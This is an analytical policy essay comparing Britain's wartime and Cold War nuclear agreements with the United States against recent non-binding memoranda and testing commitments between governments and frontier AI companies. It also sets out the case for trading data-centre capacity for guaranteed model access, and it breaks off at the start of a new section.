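# Bargaining with private AI companies instead of governments: what junior partners can secure, and whom the deals bind

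## Two nuclear agreements and why AI has a different counterparty

A junior partner is a state that depends on a stronger ally, or on that ally's companies, for a technology it cannot match alone. Britain has twice been a junior partner. From the 1940s it relied on the United States for much of the plant, material and design knowledge that nuclear weapons require, and it secured a share through agreements with the US government, chiefly the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. It now relies on American companies for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading ones, and countries that want access have begun to strike company deals, which are agreements with the developers themselves. Many of these are memoranda of understanding, written statements of intended cooperation that signatories usually draft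 to avoid creating legal duties.

Britain has a choice of counterparty in AI that it did not really have in the nuclear case. The difference depends on who holds the technology and who can block its transfer.

### The Quebec Agreement, 1943

Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, as the historian Brown observes. By September 1941 Winston Churchill, his chiefs of staff and his scientific advisers had accepted the advice of the Maud report, a secret study of whether a uranium bomb would work. The American project then outgrew the British one, and American officials grew reluctant to share information. Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's adviser, told the British ambassador that some of those officials expected to return to big business after the war and wanted to keep control of the commercial uses. The International Churchill Society (2013), which recounts the exchange,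 adds that Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, would give information only to people who could use it in the war. Margaret Gowing's *Britain and Atomic Energy, 1939–1945* (1964), the official British history, covers the dispute and its resolution in detail.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943 to restore nuclear cooperation between their countries. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) is a page or two long and has five articles about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project.

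In the first article the two leaders promised that "we will never use this agency [the bomb] against each other". In the second they promised not to use it against third parties without each other's consent, which formally gave Britain a veto over American use of the weapon. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) recounts that Britain gave formal authorisation for the bombings of Japan in 1945. It also describes how Churchill made little use of the clause, rebuffing British officials who tried during 1944 to open talks with Washington on the bomb's wartime use and its control afterwards.

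The third article barred each government from sharing any information about the project with third parties without the other's consent. This included British discoveries, so Britain needed Washington's consent to share its own scientists' work with another ally.

In return, the British government accepted in the fourth article that the President would specify the terms for any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, since the United States was carrying the heavy burden of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the President might consider "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

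How much this gave away is debatable. Churchill told the House of Commons on 13 April 1954 that the clause applied only to industrial advantages the United States had derived from its own research, plant and spending, and that Britain had always been free to develop atomic power from its own resources (Hansard, 1954). The text he signed contains no such limit. British and American officials also spent part of 1945 and 1946 on a proposed exchange of letters stating that Britain would face no restrictions on industrial use. They would hardly have needed these letters if everyone had read the clause as narrowly as Churchill later did.

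The fifth article dealt with administration. It set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members (the Secretary of War, Bush and the chemist James Conant), two British ones and a Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement. Churchill proposed a Canadian seat in a letter to its prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 11 August, and the catalogue entry in the University of Cambridge's ArchiveSearch (1943) gives Canada's part in the project as the reason. The committee had four jobs:

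- to agree the programme of work in the two countries
- to keep every section of the project under review
- to allocate scarce materials, apparatus and plant
- to settle questions about what the agreement meant

It did all this "subject to the control of the respective Governments", so neither side had handed its decisions to an independent body. Still, Britain had representatives among the officials who shared out the material.

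The rules on exchanging information were uneven. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could share all information, and scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the research were to exchange information fully and effectively. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, where the Americans were spending most of the money, the two sides promised only ad hoc arrangements, which the committee had to approve.

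Neither legislature saw any of this. Churchill told the Commons in 1954 that because of secrecy "the question of ratification did not arise", but he insisted that the agreement was "solemn, formal, and official". Clement Attlee, who had been deputy prime minister in 1943, then suggested that the War Cabinet had known an agreement existed but not its terms, and Churchill did not disagree. The British treaty database nonetheless lists the agreement as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signature, under the title *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

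### The Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958

A new arrangement replaced the Quebec terms on 7 January 1948. By then Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which tightly restricted what officials could tell any foreign government. In a State Department memorandum (*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*), Arneson conceded that the United States shared less than Britain wanted and called the Act "the inhibiting factor". In 1954 Churchill told the Commons that no agreement existed on exchanging information about the design or production of atomic weapons. The two governments signed a limited agreement in June 1955, the *Agreement for Co-operation regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (UK government, 1955), but it stayed within the Atomic Energy Act as it then stood.

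A presidential promise could not override this, because the statute bound the officials who would have had to hand over the data. President Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake, and the historian John Baylis reports that many American scientists, defence officials and politicians agreed with him and worked with British counterparts to undo it. On 2 July 1958 the US Congress (1958) changed the law to let the President authorise the exchange of secret weapons data with another nation and the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts, nuclear material for weapons and military reactors.

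To receive weapons data or material for weapons, the other nation had to have already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain, which had tested its own bomb in 1952, met this condition, but hardly any other country did. The nation also had to be contributing materially to mutual defence, and the President had to find that the cooperation would promote American security without unreasonable risk. Each agreement then had to be before Congress for sixty days, or thirty during the Congress then sitting, and the two houses could block it by passing a resolution.

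Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it came into force on 4 August. The full text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), sets separate rules for information, equipment and material.

Most of the information was for defence plans, training, delivery systems, military reactors and judging what enemies could do with atomic weapons. The two governments were to decide together what these purposes required. The government that held other secret information about the weapons themselves would decide, after consulting the other, whether the recipient needed it to improve its own "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability".

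The United States agreed to authorise the sale of one complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with spare parts and the information Britain would need to design, build and operate it. Replacement reactor cores could follow for ten years. Over the same period, the US government would itself sell the plant's fuel, which was uranium enriched in U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Article V ruled out any transfer of complete atomic weapons. It also required the recipient to use whatever it received for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless they agreed otherwise for civil uses. Neither government could pass the other's secrets, material or equipment to a third country without authorisation. The only exception was information that, according to the other government, the third country had already received.

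Ten months later the two governments widened the deal. Under the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959), the United States would also transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, and nuclear material for weapons or weapons research. Britain would send the United States nuclear material and equipment for military purposes. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan announced the amendment on 7 May 1959 and said that American law required it to be before Congress for sixty days (Hansard, 1959). It came into force on 20 July.

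Baylis has called the 1958 agreement "one of the most remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states", but its terms were guarded. Under Article I, each government cooperated only if it judged that this would promote its own security and not pose an unreasonable risk. Ending the whole agreement required both governments' consent, but either could withdraw from the exchange of information on a year's notice, first after ten years and then at five-year intervals. The governments repeatedly postponed the end date for transfers of parts and material. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (2024), which both governments signed in July of that year, removed the end date.

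### The same government promised and controlled

Washington was able to keep its nuclear promises, whether or not it did, because it owned or controlled what it was promising. At Quebec, Roosevelt offered information from a project that his War Department ran. In 1946 Congress gave a new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. The 1958 law made it a crime for anyone to manufacture, possess or export an atomic weapon except as Congress had allowed.

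Private firms were also involved. Under Article III, the US government promised to authorise "a person" to sell Britain the submarine plant, and the treaty's definition of persons includes corporations. But the sale needed the US government's permission, on terms acceptable to it, and the government supplied the fuel at the Atomic Energy Commission's published prices. The 1959 amendment applied a similar check to ordinary purchases. If Britain wanted to buy weapon components or materials from an American supplier, it had to tell the US government first, so that officials could determine whether the purchase involved secrets and complied with American law. A British negotiator who had the US government's agreement could reasonably expect the supplier to agree too.

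Article III is the closest parallel in either agreement to the position in AI. The US government promised to *authorise* a sale, but it did not promise that any particular company would sell. That distinction hardly mattered with a reactor maker that worked inside a state-controlled industry, but it may matter a great deal with an AI company.

### Two powers to refuse

A company that develops a frontier model owns the model's weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. In most cases it also runs the service through which customers use the model, on computers it owns or rents, and chooses those customers. The industry calls such models closed. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as their major developers.

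Britain's position is correspondingly weak. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes Britain as dependent on commercial relationships that the other side can alter or end. The researchers report that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, so a data centre on British soil does not by itself give Britain control of a model.

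The company's power to refuse is its ability to choose to withhold a model or a particular use of it. It needs no statute to refuse anyone, including its own government. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

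The home state, meaning the state whose law governs the company, can stop the company from serving a customer it is willing to serve. For all three of these developers, that state is the United States. One way to do this is to refuse an export licence, which is the government's permission to send controlled technology abroad or, under American rules, to release it to a foreign national even inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that take account of their users' nationality. A government can also ask the company not to serve the customer, and a company with much to lose in Washington may comply.

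A junior partner therefore needs consent from both the company and Washington, because neither can waive the other's power to refuse. Washington may forbid delivery even after the company signs, and the company may decline to sell despite an agreement with Washington, unless some law obliges it to.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British government's testers until American officials had examined them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*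 (2026). It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Proposals differ on whom junior partners should bargain with. Some would bargain with the companies, as the AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, by building data centres for them in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Others would seek guarantees from the US government because, according to the white paper behind the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), it has now shown that it can have American models withdrawn from service. A third group would rather not depend on either promise, and would use the junior partners' own laws to compel the companies or have several states build models together. Uppsala University (2026) expects that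 building models together would guarantee the member states access to them.

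## What governments and AI companies have signed

Most agreements between governments and AI companies record what the two sides hope to do together. Neither Britain's three memoranda with the leading developers nor Chile's with OpenAI obliges a company to supply a frontier model. Some agreements are more specific, though, and the companies have kept several promises they were free to break.

### The UK–OpenAI memorandum, July 2025

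Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* on 21 July 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The memorandum has four sections and only about 500 words.

In Section 1, the two sides set out their shared beliefs about what AI could do for Britain. They endorse the government's goal of building "sovereign AI in the UK", by which they mean that Britain keeps driving critical research and takes an active part in developing the technology. This is a modest idea of sovereignty, since Britain could achieve it without owning or controlling a frontier model.

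In section 2, on adoption, OpenAI and DSIT agree to "collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models across government and the private sector. The aim is to help civil servants work more efficiently and to help small businesses and citizens navigate public services. The work may include cross-department projects in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology, as well as skills workshops and efforts to gather the public's views. OpenAI sells these models, so the section is partly about finding it customers.

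Under Section 3, on infrastructure, OpenAI will work with DSIT "to identify potential routes" to deliver the priorities in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for AI. This may mean exploring whether OpenAI takes part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres built quickly. It may also mean exploring new research facilities. The two sides name no site, sum of money or number of chips.

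The fourth section, on technical information, matters most for security. OpenAI and the government agree to improve their understanding of AI capabilities and risks, and to reduce those risks. They may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models with the companies' consent, to include a new programme for sharing technical information, wider knowledge of model capabilities across government, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI does not promise to show AISI a model before release, and the section does not list the information that either side must share. The Quebec Agreement was more exact about information sharing.

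The memorandum ends with the statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". It also leaves future procurement decisions open.

The rest of the document is consistent with that ending. It uses the word "may" before a specific activity five times. It sets no end date or budget, creates no joint committee, and assigns no official to check progress. The British government keeps its freedom too, because it does not promise to buy anything, supply electricity or change any law.

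### Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Kyle had signed a similar document with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the same disclaimer, word for word, that OpenAI later accepted. Its first task is slightly more concrete, which was to explore how AI tools could improve how people find government information and services online. Anthropic and AISI would also continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

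The government and Anthropic also listed subjects they intended to explore, including scientific research, support for startups and universities, and the security of Britain's supply chain for advanced AI. They planned to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to see how AI was spreading through the economy.

The Google DeepMind memorandum of December 2025 goes further than either. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, signed it with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. DeepMind is a frontier developer that began as a British company and has its headquarters in London, but DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) names an American company, Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as Britain's counterparty.

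The memorandum promises that British scientists "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest models and tools for science, including AlphaGenome, which helps researchers interpret DNA, and the forecasting system WeatherNext. AISI is to get "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. This is the closest any of the three British memoranda comes to a supply clause, but neither side defines it. The text doesn't specify how long before release AISI would receive a model, which models count, or whether testers could examine a version without its safeguards.

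Google DeepMind also agreed to share more technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, evidence of economic effects and emerging security risks. Several other plans are closer to product development. DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

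This memorandum's general terms are longer than those in the other two. The agreement lasts 36 months from the last signature. It creates no financial commitments or obligation to pursue any commercial deal, and taking part neither helps nor hurts Google when it competes for government work. Like the other two, it is voluntary and not legally binding.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. The first subjects include AI's effect on the economy and how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

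Google DeepMind also agreed to support an intergovernmental agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the British and American governments had signed in September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the deal, the two governments planned to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" and to bring AISI closer to its American counterpart.

### Singapore, Australia and Chile

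Anthropic and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed a memorandum on 14 October 2026, at the opening of the company's Singapore office. It covers AI safety and evaluation, research on economic effects, business adoption and public-sector use (Young and Yeo, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*, 2026). It also covers incident response (CNA, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, 2026). Anthropic pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government for the evaluation work (Koh, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, 2026).

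Michael Sellitto, who runs Anthropic's policy work in the region, told reporters that Singapore would not get priority access to frontier models before their commercial release, although the memorandum does cover testing. He said the company would inform governments about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can". Benjamin Mann, the co-founder who signed for Anthropic, said it was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, which presumably means running them on computers there, but he gave no date.

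Singapore had by then signed with two other American companies, OpenAI in May 2026 and Microsoft on 12 June. The Microsoft memorandum is on testing frontier models. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) describes it as an exchange of best practices and governance frameworks.

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April, includes the usual plans for technical exchanges and skills, and the parties state that it "is not intended to have legal effect". Anthropic also said it would align its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres, a promise that does not appear in its British memorandum. Australian officials can check the company's conduct against those expectations.

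OpenAI's agreement with Chile, announced on 17 November 2026, has perhaps the plainest disclaimers of all. It commits OpenAI to no investment or infrastructure in Chile, and Chile to no minimum purchases. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed the agreement with Altman after Chile's foreign ministry had reviewed and authorised it. The two sides will explore using ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and other OpenAI products in government, train civil servants and support startups. OpenAI's representatives will attend monthly working meetings with the science ministry. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the three-page text, and GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* carries its account.

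One Chilean deputy asked whether OpenAI would gain access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The memorandum leaves the conditions on data and security to "future contracts". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, likewise reports that the parties will settle later what each will provide.

The US government did not sign this deal but has a part in it. OpenAI says the partnership is supported by the Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, in which the company is an "anchor partner". Constantin explains that the programme helps American AI firms win business abroad. A country that signs with OpenAI may therefore also be taking part in US export policy.

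### Testing promises in Britain, Seoul and Washington

Pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the company releases it to customers, began in Britain as a political promise. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give British researchers early or priority access to their models. He took the idea to a wider group at the Bletchley summit that November. States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which had 29 signatories according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and the companies made their promise separately.

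In a separate session on the summit's second day, several governments and developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, supported testing the next generation of models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The British government published the outcome as a chair's statement. This was the host's summary, which companies did not sign, and it set no schedule for handing over models.

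Sixteen AI companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it assessed severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each also agreed to explain how outside bodies, including governments, took part in its assessments.

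These commitments are useful to a junior partner mainly as public information. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. The commitments give no government a right to test or use a model. In a statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, participants noted "the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley and Seoul (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

The US government's testing agreements are similar in form. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after public release, do joint research and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The department did not publish the texts. It later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it renegotiated the two agreements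 to match the Trump administration's priorities and added others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

American testers therefore rely on voluntary agreements, as AISI does, but they work for the Commerce Department, which licenses exports. A company that disappoints the department has to deal with the same officials over its foreign sales, whereas disappointing AISI risks a poorer relationship with one foreign government.

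### The Paris Call, November 2026

Nine countries and nine companies signed the same text in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the French publication of the text, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Neither the United States nor Google is on the list.

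The signatories made broad commitments to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept responsibility according to their role, and share information about serious incidents. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help countries without their own testing body.

Developers separately agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to independent evaluation has more conditions. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already decides who tests its models could probably comply without changing anything.

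According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth. The complaint seems fair, at least on enforcement, since the call has no deadlines or penalties. It also has nothing on supply, so Britain and the eight other governments are no surer of getting a model than before they signed.

### Contracts and data-centre agreements

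Governments also buy AI services through ordinary procurement contracts. A department pays a set price for a specified service over a fixed period, and the terms normally cover security, data, service standards and what happens if the supplier fails. These contracts can include a duty to supply, which the memoranda lack.

The memoranda avoid committing to purchases. Procurement law is one likely reason. British departments generally have to let suppliers compete, so a minister who promised business to Google in a memorandum would risk a challenge from its rivals. Chile and OpenAI also left any purchase of services to later agreements. Other governments have moved more quickly to specific deals. Constantin notes that Abu Dhabi signed four with OpenAI in November 2026, covering permits and investments, and that Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version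 of the chatbot.

The main parties to data-centre agreements are usually companies rather than governments. Stargate UK, the best-known British example, was a plan by OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the British data-centre builder Nscale. When Nscale announced it in September 2025, it said that OpenAI would "explore offtake" (taking computing capacity that another company has built) of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The number might rise to 31,000 over time. Ministers could present the plan as a result of the OpenAI memorandum, but OpenAI had only agreed to explore a purchase from another company.

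### How the deals compare with the nuclear agreements

The table sets the main AI agreements beside Britain's two nuclear ones.

| Agreement | Signatories | Duty to supply | Consent over use | Information exchange | Duration | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | US president and British prime minister | No fixed quantities; a joint committee allocates scarce materials | Each needs the other's consent to use the bomb against third parties | Full within shared research fields; ad hoc for large plants | No fixed term; replaced in 1948 | No penalty; the committee settles questions of meaning |
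| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | US and British governments | US authorises the sale of one submarine reactor plant and supplies its fuel for ten years | Limits on purpose; no transfer to third countries without authorisation | Wide, if each government judges it safe and useful | Open-ended, with set dates for leaving the information exchange | No penalty |
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Technology secretary and chief executive | None | None | Continued research with AISI | No term | None |
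| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Technology secretary and chief executive | None | None | Possible new programme with AISI | No term | None |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Technology secretary and DeepMind's chief executive, for Google LLC | Priority access for AISI and scientists, without legal force | None | "Enhanced" exchange on capabilities and risks | 36 months | None |
| Singapore–Anthropic, October 2026 | Senior official and co-founder | No priority access before release | None announced | Technical exchanges, evaluation, incident reports | None announced | None announced |
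| Chile–OpenAI, November 2026 | Science minister and chief executive | None | None reported | Monthly working meetings | None reported | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies only | None | Each company sets its own risk limits | Public safety frameworks | No term | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | None | None | Disclosure of risks, evaluation results and incidents | No term | None |
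| US testing agreements, 2024, renegotiated 2026 | Commerce Department institute and companies | Models for testing before and after release, on a voluntary basis | None announced | Joint research and safety feedback | None announced | None announced |

The last column is nearly empty for the nuclear agreements too. Britain could not have taken the United States to a tribunal for withholding a reactor, so the lack of a penalty does not by itself make the AI deals weaker than the nuclear ones.

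The agreements fall short in the third column. In 1958 Britain was promised a particular object, and an official in London could tell whether it had arrived. A company that promises AISI "priority technical access" could give it a model a month before release or two days before, and claim either way to have kept its promise.

Britain has also lost the formal say over the use of atomic weapons that the Quebec Agreement gave it. No AI memorandum gives a junior partner a comparable right over what a company or the US government does with a frontier model, but the company's terms of service restrict what its government customers may do.

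### What the companies delivered

Pre-release testing started slowly. In April 2024, Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the British institute access to its next models, although both were about to release them. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In December 2025, the British institute described its work with Google DeepMind, including model testing, as a productive two-year partnership. This is a substantial result for promises with no legal force, and it lasted until the White House intervened in September 2026.

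OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline they had accepted in the Seoul commitments.

After Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic, DSIT chose the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum, whose first task was to explore this kind of service. Google DeepMind (2025) promised British scientists priority access to four AI systems and announced plans for its first automated science laboratory. The government published its memorandum with the company the next day.

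Asian governments have received offices and promises of money. Anthropic's Singapore office is its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region. It had opened one in Seoul in June, when it also announced a safety memorandum with South Korea's science ministry. It is hard to know how much the memoranda influenced these openings, because both places are attractive markets and the company might well have opened the offices anyway. The Singapore announcement included no investment figure or headcount (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

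OpenAI promised more. Its memorandum with Singapore came with a commitment of more than S$300 million, according to MDDI, the ministry that signed it. The money is for an applied AI laboratory, OpenAI's first outside the United States, and the company also plans more than 200 technical jobs in Singapore over the next few years. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) says OpenAI gave no timeframe for spending the S$300 million, so the company can't yet be called late.

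An announced investment can mean little, as British ministers learnt when OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted the company as saying it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Nscale had named only one location, Cobalt Park in north-east England. Computer Weekly found that nobody had applied for planning permission for new data-centre capacity there or started building it.

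People disagreed about the reasons. OpenAI objected in particular to uncertainty over British copyright law, after the government dropped a plan that would have let developers train models on protected works more freely. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", because European countries have similar copyright rules. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans might explain more. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, suspected that OpenAI was reducing its risks before a stock market listing and perhaps pressing ministers for support. Whatever the reason, OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never agreed to build.

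A second project lost its main customer in October 2026. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity at a data centre that Nscale planned in Loughton, north-east of London. It confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Grid delays had also pushed the £2 billion scheme's electricity connection back to the 2030s. Nscale said it remained committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). Britain's power supply problems may have mattered as much as anything Microsoft had or had not signed.

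Both cases are reasons to be cautious about the investment totals that governments publish. DSIT (2025) announced that the Technology Prosperity Deal had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November 2025 alone. That figure counts money that companies had committed, as they had for Loughton.

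## The case for bargaining with the companies

A government could ask a company for much more than the memoranda contain. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the fullest case for doing so. He recommends that junior partners, which he calls middle powers, offer data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access. He calls this "compute-for-access", where "compute" means computing capacity. In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that no existing deal included such a guarantee.

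### Why Leicht prefers the companies to Washington

Leicht thinks an agreement with the US government can fail over a dispute unrelated to AI. His example is the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, which stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), he wrote that the Trump administration habitually uses different kinds of American power together, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. A country that relies on Washington for AI would therefore have to stay on good terms with it on everything else.

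One stalled deal is weak evidence for this. The Technology Prosperity Deal was only a memorandum, whereas the Mutual Defence Agreement, a treaty, is still in force after 68 years.

Leicht also argues that money alone won't secure access. It costs a software company almost nothing to serve one more customer, so it wants to sell to everyone. But each use of a frontier model takes up a lot of computing capacity, which developers are short of. In spring 2026 Anthropic was so short that it sought space in data centres run by others, including its rival xAI. Leicht expects developers to ration access, partly for security reasons, and American politicians to want American firms served first. A government that is only an "interested buyer" would then have little influence, but one that can supply capacity might have more.

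The host country could offer sites, funding, electricity or political tolerance of data centres, according to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Speed matters most. A big one realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, he told 80,000 Hours, so a country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years would have a strong offer. In return the company would promise "access parity", meaning it would sell in the host country any model it sold on the US commercial market. The promise would not cover models supplied to the US government, because Leicht thinks national security makes that parity much harder to negotiate.

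If the company broke its promise, the host could withdraw the cheap electricity, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it could not run. The company would face the same loss if Washington ordered it to break its promise, so it would have a financial reason to lobby for an exception, and the host would gain an advocate in Washington. Leicht imagines Nvidia and Anthropic jointly asking American officials to exempt allies, or at least the countries where the two companies have data centres.

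All of this depends on whether the host government would really cut the power. A data centre in Britain can serve customers in America, so if Washington barred British customers and British ministers did nothing, the company would lose some sales but keep the computing capacity it came for.

### What a good deal would contain

Leicht wants each country to have government-backed framework agreements with several major developers. In *Import Imperatives*, published in February 2026, he explained that such an agreement would settle what the developer provides to the government. It would also set guarantees and conditions for the developer's contracts with the country's private firms. He considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable for something so important, because the companies setting the terms are young and still experimenting with their prices and products.

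He would write these agreements to deal with three risks. The mildest is that the developer raises its prices or stops offering its best version. The remedy is being able to switch developers, so a government should avoid data centres that can run only one developer's models and should have software that lets it swap models.

A more serious risk is that the supplier restricts supply, either to keep prices up or to free computing capacity for other uses, such as training its next model. No country can stockpile AI as it can oil, and a supplier can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. Leicht suggests drawing on data centres in several countries and having some at home.

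He accepts that no country can fully rule out the worst risk, a complete cut-off. He recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work, with suitable contracts. He would also keep a second-tier developer, such as Mistral, in operation somewhere among close allies as a fallback.

These remedies depend less on the company's promises as the danger becomes more serious. A well-drafted contract can help a lot with prices, but Leicht mostly recommends guarding against a cut-off by having an alternative.

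The existing deals fell far short of this. OpenAI's Stargate projects, its data-centre agreements with particular countries, were mostly too small to serve a whole economy. Leicht estimated in *The Future of AI Export Deals*, written in autumn 2025, that Stargate UK would provide computing power equal to 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reserved for specific public-sector purposes. The United Arab Emirates had a much larger project, but it had struggled even to get American permission to import the chips and was in no position to demand access guarantees as well. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Stargate Norway had the beginnings of such a bargain before OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over.

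Leicht also found that developers wanted customers who would find it hard to leave, while importing governments wanted the freedom to do so. One way to make leaving harder is to supply chips that run the developer's own models especially well, as Google can.

They also differed over ties to the US government. A developer that works closely with Washington gets financial and diplomatic help with exports, but an importer trying to depend less on America may turn the developer down because of those ties. Many governments also did not know what they would need in five years. A country might buy one large cluster for training models and later find that its factories needed many small sites that respond quickly.

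### Offering industry instead of electricity

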